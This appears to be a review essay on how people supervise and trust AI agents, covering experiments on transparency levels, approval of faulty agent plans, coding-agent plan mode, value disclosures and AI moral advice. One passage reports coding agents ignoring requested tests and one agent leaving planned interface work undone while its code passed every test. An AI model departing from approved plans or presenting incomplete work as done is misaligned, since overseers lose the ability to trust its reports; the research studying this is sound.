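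A larger experiment, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), assigned 131 people to receive explanations from either templates or a language model, and paid a bonus for better plans. Both groups had explanations, and the researchers kept only participants who had used them at least once, so the experiment can compare the two ways of delivering explanations but can't show whether either is better than none.

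If the robot's model is wrong, the person needs a way to correct it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows this on a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's lists of known objects, visible objects and possible actions. It might explain that the robot can't open a drawer because its model shows the drawer as already open. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the system updates the robot's model.

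In tests on 40 prepared situations, each run three times, the system correctly explained every case where the robot had failed to find an object. It correctly explained 79% of cases where a condition for an action was unmet, and 92% once it had a dictionary for obscure labels, such as a cabinet listed under its product name. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users. Such a test would need to include cases where the user is wrong and the robot is right, because a system that accepts every correction could turn a sound plan into a faulty one.

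## Explaining plans to people who supervise agents

The wheelchair-mounted arm gives an explanation when its user asks why it can't do something. Many agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions) instead show a plan before they start, and a supervisor decides whether to approve it. Some systems show only the steps, others add a plan justification, and some let the supervisor edit the plan. Each of these features could affect whether people accept good plans and reject bad ones, so an experiment that changes several at once can't show which mattered.

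### Levels of transparency

Military researchers studied this question early because they wanted one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles. In 2014, Jessie Chen and co-workers published a model that sorts what an agent can show its operator into three levels of transparency. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews the experiments that followed.

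| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | A boat will search sector A1 |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the plan | The speed and sensor coverage of each vehicle |
| 3 | Predicted results and their uncertainty | Fog may affect the boat's speed |

Level 1 shows the operator a plan without an explanation, and level 2 adds a justification for the plan. An operator at level 3 also sees everything from levels 1 and 2.

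*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three levels of explanation: a plan alone, a plan with the agent's reasoning, and a plan with the agent's reasoning and uncertainty. Participants played an operator who directs unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent proposed two plans and recommended one. Every participant completed eight missions at each level, and on three of the eight the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

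Participants accepted correct recommendations about 76% of the time when they saw only the plan, 87% when they also saw the reasoning, and 89% when they saw the uncertainty too. Most of the gain came from adding the reasoning. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100% on this measure, but Mercado and colleagues also measured correct rejections and report that overall performance rose with transparency.

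In this task, a justification could help expose a bad plan because participants received intelligence messages during each mission that the agent might not have taken into account. If the display listed speed and sensor coverage as the reasons for a plan, an operator who had just read that the commander cared about something else could see what was missing. A supervisor who knows no more than the agent wouldn't have this advantage.

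Trust also rose, though Bhaskara reports that it did so only when the display included uncertainty. Greater transparency did not increase participants' workload, either by their own ratings or on objective measures, and it did not slow their responses.

Other experiments in Bhaskara's review gave less consistent results, though reasons still seem to help operators more reliably than extra detail about those reasons does. When participants monitored a robot squad member on a route with obstacles, showing them its reasoning raised trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. In a study on choosing routes for a convoy, showing the reasoning improved the combined rate of correct acceptances and rejections only marginally. Telling participants how old the information behind the reasoning was did not help further, perhaps because they didn't know how to interpret an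 hour-old report of fog.

### A robot scout with a faulty camera

An explanation could also help a supervisor discover that the agent is defective. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had 160 people search a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting the gear on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it had to start the search over.

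Each participant worked with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that could miss armed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Within each set of three, one robot only said whether the building was safe, one also gave its confidence as a percentage, and one also reported what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. These additions explain a single assessment rather than justify a plan. Each time participants entered a building, they found out whether the robot had been right, so the sensor reports could show them which sensor was failing.

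Overall, the explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust in it and the team's performance. Wang and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and recorded compliance, or how far people followed the robot's declarations.

A person can trust the robot's assessment and still not act on its declaration. Suppose the robot declares a doctor's office safe with 67% confidence. Someone who accepts that figure expects a 33% chance of having to start again if they enter without the gear. Wearing the gear adds a minute, so it is worthwhile if a restart would take more than three minutes (0.33 × 3 ≈ 1). Lower compliance can therefore be a sign that an explanation worked, particularly with the faulty robot, whose "safe" declarations were sometimes wrong while its "dangerous" ones were not.

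### Faulty plans that looked complete

Language-model agents can write a tidy plan for almost any request, but the plan may not work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people handle such plans. In the study, 248 people used a simulated everyday assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model already dated by then. For each of six tasks, the assistant had a numbered plan and turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Three of the six plans had a fault.

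All participants saw the plans. About half could edit them by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of this, about half could take part in the execution by approving each action, giving feedback on it or specifying a different one. None of the plans came with reasons, so the experiment tests editing and step-by-step approval but not plan justification.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plans; these figures were calculated from the published rates. The last column shows how often the agent completed the task correctly when users took no part in planning or execution.

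| Task | Fault in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | No step to find the full card number | 84% | 78% |
| Television repair | A last step that matches no available action | 94% | 44% |
| Alarm | None | 95% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

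On average, people trusted 87% of the correct plans and 87% of the faulty ones. According to He and colleagues, this was because the plans seemed plausible. All of them had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said the plans "look nice".

The faults were unusual, however. The currency plan has the agent buy euros and then sell dollars, as requested, but it fails because both transactions are in the same main step and this agent performs only one action per step. Participants learned this rule in a tutorial, but anyone who judged the plan by its content would have had no reason to object. The result is stronger evidence that people miss technical faults than that they would approve a plan with a bad idea in it.

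The scoring also complicates the result, because He and colleagues call trust "calibrated" if a person trusts a correct plan or distrusts a faulty one, even though the question was about the outcome. People were therefore marked wrong for trusting the card repayment plan, although the agent usually completed that task correctly, and right for trusting the Japan plan, after which the agent nearly always chose an unsuitable itinerary. The main finding still holds if we look at outcomes instead, since people trusted correct and faulty plans equally, although the correct plans led to a correct result 66% of the time and the faulty ones 41%.

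People were more likely to notice a problem after the agent had acted. In the currency task, the agent never completed both transactions for people who couldn't edit the plan. Only 16% of them distrusted the plan, but 46% distrusted the execution. More than half still missed the failure, but a missing transaction seems easier to spot than the step in a plan that will cause it.

### What editing and step-by-step approval changed

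Letting people edit plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the quality of the final plans, which He and colleagues rated from 1 to 5.

| Planning | Execution | Average plan quality | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 3.8 | 54% |
| Automatic | With user | 3.8 | 53% |
| With user | Automatic | 3.6 | 47% |
| With user | With user | 3.7 | 56% |

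The overall differences in correct results were not statistically significant, but editing had opposite effects on individual tasks. It raised the share of correct results for the currency plans from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged correct plans. For the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when execution was automatic, and from 89% to 82% when users took part in it. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, possibly because being invited to edit made them think the plan needed it. They used the button for deleting a step more often than those for adding and splitting steps combined.

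Taking part in execution helped users most with the trip to Japan, where they could stop the agent from choosing the wrong itinerary. Correct results rose from about 5% to 23%. The plan for this trip was sound, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

People who took part in planning also reported more mental demand and frustration, and those who took part in either stage were less confident about that stage. Their general trust in the assistant did not change significantly. Their lower confidence did not help them reject more of the faulty plans.

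GPT-3.5-turbo made many mistakes that a current agent would avoid. Even with a perfect plan, it got the wrong result in about a third of cases. People who approve a newer agent's work step by step probably have fewer mistakes to correct, but there is less reason to think people have become better at spotting a fault in a well-written plan.

### Approving a coding agent's plan

Software developers now routinely approve agents' plans. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the existing code, proposes which files to change and how, and waits for permission to start. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing these plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just approving them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could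 undo the changes or expected to check the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

High approval rates are therefore hard to interpret, because they could reflect either good plans or careless reading. The HULA system requires engineers to approve its coding plans, and in a deployment cited by Felder and colleagues, they approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated.

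Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that makes plans easier to examine. A Waypoint plan lists the assumptions it depends on and the evidence for each. It also gives reasons for the main decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected, and checks the finished code must pass. Developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or edit the text. In ordinary plan mode, they mostly read the plan as one long text and ask for changes in a chat.

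Sixteen developers used both tools, planning one new feature with each for a bookmark manager whose code they had not seen. Half worked with Claude Sonnet 5 and half with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale, p = 0.035) and trusted Waypoint more (3.81 against 3.25). The researchers tested each questionnaire item separately, so a single p-value of this size is weak evidence.

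The developers did no better on a quiz after using Waypoint, although 15 of the 16 thought it had helped them better understand what the agent would do. The quiz was a limited test of that understanding, because only one of its three questions was about the plan and the other two were about the existing code.

Developers may still have been justified in being more willing to approve the plans, because they judged them after revising them. With Waypoint, they made 83 requests or comments, compared with 54 in ordinary plan mode, and asked for tests or other evidence 20 times instead of 6. They also spent an average of 18 minutes on review and revision, instead of 8. They therefore made fewer requests per minute with Waypoint, so the extra time may explain much of the increase. Direct editing probably contributed little, since developers left 56 comments in Waypoint and edited the text only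 twice.

Waypoint changed how the agent wrote the plan, which reasons it gave, how people could respond and how the agent carried out the work, so the experiment can't show which change made people more ready to approve. It also can't show whether people would have rejected a bad plan, because the researchers did not plant any faults. Agents implemented all 32 approved plans, and every result passed every test of the requested features, as did 16 further runs in which the agent had no plan.

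Those 16 runs come closest in the experiment to isolating the effect of a plan, but they concern the agent's work rather than a supervisor's decision. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls it an open question whether saved plans improve software projects, and suggests comparing how often developers later undo changes that had a plan and those that did not.

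Researchers have started to run experiments with deliberate faults in agents' finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people checked records of what a computer-use agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf, had done. They found errors faster with a redesigned record, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Neither result shows how people judge a plan before the agent acts, but the same mixture of sound and subtly flawed material would also work for testing plans.

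### When the agent departs from the approved plan

Even a supervisor who judges plans perfectly controls only the plan, which the agent may not follow. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 coding-agent runs, in which the agents often deviated from the plans they were given. Good plans helped the agents resolve more issues, but with poor plans they performed worse than with no plan.

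Felder and colleagues traced 51 of the developers' requests from the approved plans to the finished code. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 in ordinary plan mode. Most of the requests they ignored in ordinary plan mode were for tests, a final check or delivery in small stages. Waypoint also instructed the agent to record evidence for each check as it worked, so agents may have followed more requests because of those instructions rather than because of how Waypoint presented the plan.

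One agent in ordinary plan mode finished the server side of a feature but stopped before making the web and mobile changes it had planned. Its code still passed every test of the requested features, because the tests did not cover the interface. A developer who had read the plan carefully and then relied on the test results would have believed the work was complete.

Developers also care whether they can undo an agent's actions and work out afterwards what happened, according to interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The study recommends keeping limits on what an agent may do in force when it changes its plan. For example, an agent with permission to edit one part of a program would have to ask again before editing another, whatever reasons it gave for the change.

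## Showing users an AI system's values

Even a careful plan leaves an agent some choices to make along the way, and a user might want to know which priorities it will apply to them. A value disclosure can provide this information before the system gives any advice. But disclosing a priority is different from having the same priority as the user or acting on it. The clinic's assistant could say that it puts waiting times first without letting this affect its advice, or act on the manager's priority without mentioning it. Experiments on values differ in whether they varied disclosure, agreement with the user, or the system's behavior, so results that seem to conflict may concern different effects.

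### Essays written with an AI's "values" on display

Earlier research had found that AI suggestions for how to continue a text make people's writing more alike and more Western. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) hoped that people would write more in their own words if they first saw that the AI had values, and tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They had 76 Americans and 73 Indians each write two short texts while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. The first text was about a favourite food or festival, and the second was either about a favourite celebrity or an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey, and participants could accept them with the Tab key.

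To give the AI values, they picked 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and put each to GPT-4o at least ten times. They averaged its answers on rating scales and took its most common answer to multiple-choice questions. In the resulting profile, family, friends and work are very important and politics is not important at all. Religion is "not very important", although God's importance scores 7 out of 10. Participants saw the profile as bar charts, in one of four arrangements:

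- **No overview** (40 people): they answered the 15 questions about their own values, then wrote.
- **Overview only** (39 people): they saw the AI's values, wrote, and answered the questions afterwards.
- **Survey, then overview** (34 people): they answered the questions, saw the AI's values, then wrote.
- **Survey, then comparison** (36 people): they answered the questions, saw the AI's values next to their own, then wrote.

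Reliance here means the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI, so suggestions that people accepted and later deleted don't count. The researchers measured uniqueness by using a model to represent each text as a list of numbers, then comparing texts on the same topic within each group. A score of 1 means two texts are identical, so lower scores mean more distinctive writing.

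| Group | Reliance | Relative change | Similarity of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overview | 36.4% | – | 0.531 |
| Overview only | 23.8% | −35% | 0.462 |
| Survey, then overview | 29.7% | −18% | 0.581 |
| Survey, then comparison | 32.2% | −12% | 0.596 |

Gao and colleagues report that seeing the AI's values reduced reliance by 20% on average (7 or 8 percentage points). Much of this comes from the overview-only group, the only one that differed significantly from the group with no overview. In that group, reliance was lower in both countries (36% against 51% among Indians, and 11% against 22% among Americans). However, a test of all four groups together found no significant difference in reliance (p = 0.127). The pairwise tests also treated each person's two texts as independent. If people relied on the AI to a similar extent in both texts, the p-values from those tests are too low.

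Reliance fell least in the group that saw the direct comparison, although the three groups that saw the AI's values did not differ significantly. Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison to reduce reliance most, because it would make differences in values easier to notice. They suggest that it made the AI seem more like a person, or that people felt the charts oversimplified their values. A comparison also shows people where they agree with the AI. Someone who learns that the AI shares their view of family has less reason to reject its suggestions, which could cancel out the drop in reliance among people whose values differ greatly from the AI's.

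An exploratory analysis fits this idea. Among participants who saw the AI's values, those whose own answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly because of differences in social values. But the analysis didn't adjust for country, and Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI, compared with 18% for Americans. If the Indian participants' answers were closer to the AI's, the association could reflect some other difference between the two groups.

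The order of the tasks could explain the overview-only result more simply. Only that group wrote without having just answered 15 questions about their own values. Its texts were the most distinctive, while the two groups that took the survey and then saw the AI's values wrote texts that were more alike than those of people who never saw the AI's values. Perhaps the survey made people's writing more similar by making them think about family and religion just before they described a festival. The fairest test of the overview compares "no overview" with "survey, then overview", because these groups differ only in whether they saw it. Reliance was 6.7 points lower with the overview, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.114). A fifth group that saw neither the survey nor the overview before writing would show how much the survey itself matters.

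### Neutral suggestions and the quality of the writing

The AI's suggestions did not depend on the profile. GPT-4o produced both the profile and the suggestions, but its instructions for writing suggestions did not include the values. Gao and colleagues later had GPT-4o classify all 21,557 suggestions as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards each of the 15 values. For every value, at least 65% of suggestions were neutral, and for eight of the values at least 97% were. Suggestions most often supported leisure (35%) and family (30%), which is unsurprising when people write about food and festivals. Fewer than 1% contradicted any given value.

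The overview therefore gave people little help in deciding which suggestions to reject. The shopping robot in Kasenberg and colleagues' experiment disclosed the same ranking of rules that its planner used, so its owner could predict what it would do. An explanation can also cite a value as the reason for one piece of advice, or a preference as the reason for one action, but this overview was not attached to any particular suggestion. If it reduced reliance, it probably did so as a general reminder that the AI has a point of view. An invented overview might have worked just as well. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a false one. If the false one also reduced reliance, companies could change how much people rely on a system by publishing values unrelated to its behaviour.

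Lower reliance also doesn't mean better writing. The suggestions were not right or wrong, so accepting fewer of them does not mean less overreliance. The researchers did not rate the quality of the texts, but they looked for personal details, such as the story behind a family recipe, and found them in 60% of texts in the overview-only group and 39% in the group with no overview. Such details probably improve an essay about a favourite food, but a request for leave hardly needs them, and those emails stayed impersonal in every group. Gao and colleagues caution that people should still be able to use suggestions they find helpful.

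### Why similar values can go with more trust

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 people imagined rescuing a hostage with advice from five AI agents. Each participant first completed a questionnaire that ranked ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, by their importance to that person. The first agent promoted the participant's two most important values, the second agent the next two, and so on.

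All the agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice based on their values. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police but let the participant choose the equipment. Participants rated how similar each agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to the agents they rated as more similar (a rank correlation of 0.46). In a simple linear model, perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. When participants chose one agent to take into the building, over 72% took the one they had rated highest on similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values and 23% said the agent's advice was balanced.

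However, the attempt to control similarity failed. Participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, which was supposed to match them best. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire measured what people valued in general, while a hostage rescue made other values, such as security, more relevant. Because the control failed, the study shows only a correlation between similarity and trust, and trust may have affected the ratings of similarity. The agents also gave different advice, so people may have felt that an agent shared their values because they agreed with its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* addresses this problem by studying advisers whose decisions and value-based reasoning match the user's in different ways.

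Both findings can hold because the hostage study compared agents with more and less similar values, while the essay study compared people who saw an AI's values with people who didn't. Suppose writers take 36% of their text from an AI whose values they don't know. After the values are disclosed, the half who share them still take 36%, while the half who disagree with them take only 20%. Average reliance falls to 28%, although the people most similar to the AI still rely on it most. Disclosure could have this effect if people had assumed that a writing tool had no values, because it could then reveal a disagreement they hadn't expected.

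The studies also measured different outcomes. The hostage study measured trust, mainly by questionnaire, while Gao and colleagues measured reliance and did not report trust. Trust and reliance can differ, since a writer may trust an AI and still want to describe a childhood memory without its help.

### Stated commitments to honesty, transparency and fairness

A system can also claim to value honesty or fairness, which users are less likely to disagree with because most would approve of these values. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims with 160 people who estimated the calories in photographed dishes. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked one of four answers and then saw the AI's answer with an explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate the calories better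 than they could. Finally, they chose whether to submit its answer or their own. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 rounds.

One group saw a short explanation giving the data source and the calorie total. In the other three groups, the explanation usually began with a statement such as "I think it is important to be honest", followed by information that fitted the claim. The honesty version described the AI's uncertainty, and the transparency version described how it reached its answer. The fairness version warned of possible bias, for instance that only people from Western countries had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry.

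Mehrotra and colleagues define appropriate trust by comparing three things in each round: whom the participant believed to be better, whose answer was actually closer to the truth, and whose answer the participant submitted. Trust is appropriate if

- the participant submits the answer of whichever party they believe is better, and
- that answer is at least as close to the truth as the other one.

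People over-trust if they believe in the AI and submit its answer when their own was closer. They under-trust if they believe in themselves and submit their own answer when the AI's was closer. They are inconsistent if they submit an answer that goes against their stated belief, and the outcome can be good or bad. The last row of the table totals the two categories in which people submitted an answer at least as good as the alternative.

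| Share of rounds | Short explanation | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Inconsistent, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistent, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Submitted an answer at least as good | 74.5% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 77.0% |

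Appropriate trust was 13.4 percentage points more common with the fairness explanation than with the short one, a statistically significant difference. But people submitted an answer at least as good as the alternative only 2.5 points more often. Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from people acting in line with their stated beliefs.

The definition also depends on the result of each round. Someone who knows nothing about Burmese food has good reason to use the AI's answer, but counts as over-trusting if their own guess happened to be closer.

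The honesty explanation did better on trust in the AI, which participants could adjust after each round on a slider from 0 to 100. In the regression, trust was about 8 points higher with the honesty explanation than with the short one when the AI had just been wrong, but only about 3 points higher when it had been right. People who saw the honesty explanation were more forgiving of errors, but hardly any better at judging when to believe the AI.

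The experiment can't show whether the stated commitments themselves had any effect, because the three longer explanations also contained extra information about uncertainty or bias and averaged 125 to 130 words, compared with 55 for the short one. Researchers could isolate the effect of claiming to value fairness by giving two groups the same warning about bias and including the opening claim for only one of them.

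### Robots that act on a person's priorities

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied what happens when a system adopts a person's priorities. In a video game, students searched 40 sites in a town where gunmen might be hiding. At each site, an AI system recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. This took about 15 seconds, but anyone who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. Players therefore had to weigh their health against time:

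total cost = w × health lost + (1 − w) × time lost

where w is the weight that the player gives to health.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by the same four researchers (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), uses a simulation that shows why different weights can lead to opposite recommendations. A player who meets a gunman without protection loses 10 units of health, and using the armoured robot for protection takes 10 units of time. If the chance of a gunman is 60%, a cautious player who gives health a weight (w) of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3 expects to lose 4.2 (0.7 × 0.6 × 10) without the robot and 3 (0.3 × 10) with it, so using the robot is better for that player. A system that gives both a weight of 0.5 calculates losses of 3 without the robot and 5 with it, so it recommends going in without the robot.

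The students completed one mission with each of three versions of the system. One assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another estimated the student's weight from their choices, repeatedly raising the probability of weights that would make those choices likely, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third made the same estimate and adopted the student's priorities. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the system started from a good estimate based on data from earlier players. In the second, with 24 other students, it had no such data and started by treating all weights as equally likely.

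| System | Trust, good starting estimate | Agreement | Trust, no starting estimate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed shared priorities | 73 | 36.0 | 42 | 28.2 |
| Learned the student's priorities but kept its own | 71 | 35.3 | 45 | 28.7 |
| Learned and adopted the student's priorities | 72 | 36.0 | 65 | 35.6 |

Trust is the average rating out of 100, and agreement is how many of the 40 recommendations students followed. Adapting raised trust only when the system began without a good estimate of what the students wanted. When it began with a good estimate, its priorities were already close to theirs, so it had little to adapt. In that experiment, students reported less intention to rely on the adaptive system than on the one that never learned. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive system was harder to predict because its behaviour changed.

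Trust was not clearly higher when the system learned a student's priorities but did not act on them. Disclosure can't explain the increase in trust either, because the students were not told which version they were using. The results suggest that trust depended on whether the recommendations fitted the student's priorities, regardless of how that fit came about.

Bhat and colleagues, who report the results for the 24 students in both papers, note that the students' choices were very similar with all three versions of the system. The adaptive version had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway, so the increase in agreement doesn't mean that it had more influence. The researchers scored performance using each student's own stated balance between health and time, and it did not improve significantly, perhaps for the same reason. The students could see the estimated threat at each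 site and had enough information to decide well alone.

A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also found that people considered a robot less trustworthy when it misjudged their attitude to risk, and that their trust declined over time. Bhat and colleagues cite similar evidence that people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adapting their driving style to the user's preferences.

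In the simulation, a mismatch in priorities reduced trust mainly when gunmen were common. This result partly reflects how the researchers built the simulated people, who gained or lost trust depending on whether the recommendation turned out better than the alternative by their own priorities. Even with shared priorities, trust was generally low when both the person and the system were extremely cautious. The system recommended protection because of what might be inside, but the person judged the advice after the search, and if the building was empty, the precaution seemed like a waste of time.

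## Moral advice with and without shared reasons

Several experiments suggest that people follow moral advice about as readily without reasons as with them. One might expect people to pay close attention to an adviser's reasons, because moral dilemmas have no score like the one in the search game that Bhat and colleagues used, where players could see how much health and time they lost with each choice.

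### The footbridge dilemma

In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pushing a large stranger off a bridge onto the track would stop it. Participants read advice for or against pushing him, then judged whether pushing him was right. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser.

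The working paper *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that 70% of people judged pushing right when ChatGPT argued for it, compared with 27% when ChatGPT argued against it. When ChatGPT advised pushing without giving an argument, 77% judged it right. Neither the argument nor the adviser's identity made a significant difference, whether the advice was to push (p = 0.36) or not to (p = 0.19).

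Everyone in the experiment got advice, so the 43-point gap is between people given opposite recommendations and doesn't show how people would have judged without advice. In other research, most people oppose pushing the stranger, so the advice to push probably accounts for more of the gap than the advice against it.

The design could detect a moderate effect of reasons but not a small one. Suppose half the participants saw an argument, and about 73% of people agreed with the advice. The standard error of the difference in agreement between those with and without an argument is then

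√(2 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 634) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 7 points, or 2.8 standard errors. It would miss a 3-point effect nearly four times out of five. The published tests are even less sensitive because they split the participants by the direction of the advice and compare four groups at once. The experiment therefore shows that the argument contributed much less than the recommendation, but not that it contributed nothing.

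Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone who finds both options terrible can stop deliberating by adopting any clear recommendation. This would explain why it didn't matter who gave the advice or whether they gave reasons for it. But the experiment did not vary how much people wanted to escape, so it did not test this explanation.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) offers some independent support. In two studies with 1,925 people, those more afraid of being wrong were more influenced by advice from both experts and ChatGPT, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers across four studies, and concluded that people adopt moral advice to save effort.

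### Small dilemmas and absurd reasons

Unexplained advice also influences people on minor matters, so the wish to escape a terrible choice can't be the whole explanation. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale, talked to an AI adviser about other problems, then saw its advice and answered the same question again.

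In the experiment that tested reasons, all 663 people received advice to take the selfish option. One group also got sensible reasons for it, such as what a seller could do with another $100. A second group got the advice without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the text equally long. The third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice. The first figure is calculated from the published averages.

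| What followed the recommendation | Average movement towards the advice |
|---|---|
| Sensible reasons | about 10 points |
| Neutral summary of the dilemma | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | −7 points |

Advice with sensible reasons did not differ significantly in its effect from advice with none, and Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it seems good enough. Absurd reasons clearly weakened the advice and even pushed people against the recommendation, a reversal the researchers had not predicted.

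The evidence that sensible reasons add nothing is weaker. The first two groups differed by 3 points, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of about 2 points for that difference. Its 95% interval therefore runs from 1 point less movement with reasons to 7 points more. Sensible reasons might have had no effect or doubled the effect of the recommendation.

The reasons may also have added little because the dilemmas made them obvious. People don't need an adviser to point out that $300 is more than $200, or that five deaths are worse than one. The neutral summary even included the higher offer, so readers could supply the argument themselves. A reason people hadn't thought of, such as a legal duty to keep the agreement, might have a larger effect.

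In another of these experiments, a record of bad advice lowered people's trust in an AI adviser but did not detectably reduce its influence. The adviser first gave 490 people either useful advice or nonsense. For example, it told one person who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useful advice at 38 and the nonsense at −33. The adviser then gave both groups the same sensible advice on a dilemma, and the two groups changed their answers by similar amounts.

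### Advisers who share a decision or a reason

These experiments compared giving reasons with giving none, but did not compare reasons that appeal to different people. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an adviser can match a person. An adviser has decision alignment if it recommends the option the person's values favour, and reason alignment if its stated reasons appeal to the value the person ranks higher.

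The 121 participants first read 21 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to themselves. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how important each participant considered values such as benevolence (care for people close to them), achievement and security. Participants then read eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other.

In one dilemma, the writer's best friend, Maya, is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the writer is exhausted and behind on a presentation for Monday. Benevolence favours going to the party, and achievement favours staying home to work. Language models wrote arguments for both options from both values. For a participant who ranks benevolence higher, they make up the following advisers:

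| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Go to the party | Maya needs a close friend beside her |
| Decision-aligned | Go to the party | It shows that you can handle pressure and builds your reputation |
| Reason-aligned | Stay home | You would be too depleted to be warm, and can give Maya real attention later |
| Not shown | Stay home | The presentation is a test of your competence |

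For a participant who ranks achievement higher, the same four texts swap roles. Each adviser kept its type through all eight dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants chose which of the three advisers they would want to ask about a similar decision.

They chose the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. The reason-aligned adviser led the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 13.7). Park and colleagues interpret this as interest in an alternative that still appeals to what the person cares about.

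### Why the opposing adviser came first

The two advisers who recommended the value-favoured option together received 60% of the choices, so the third adviser's 40% doesn't mean that most people preferred the opposite recommendation. The results almost exactly match what would happen if people ignored the reasons and chose only by recommendation, picking at random between advisers who agreed. If 60% preferred the value-favoured option, its two advisers would get 30% each and the other adviser 40%.

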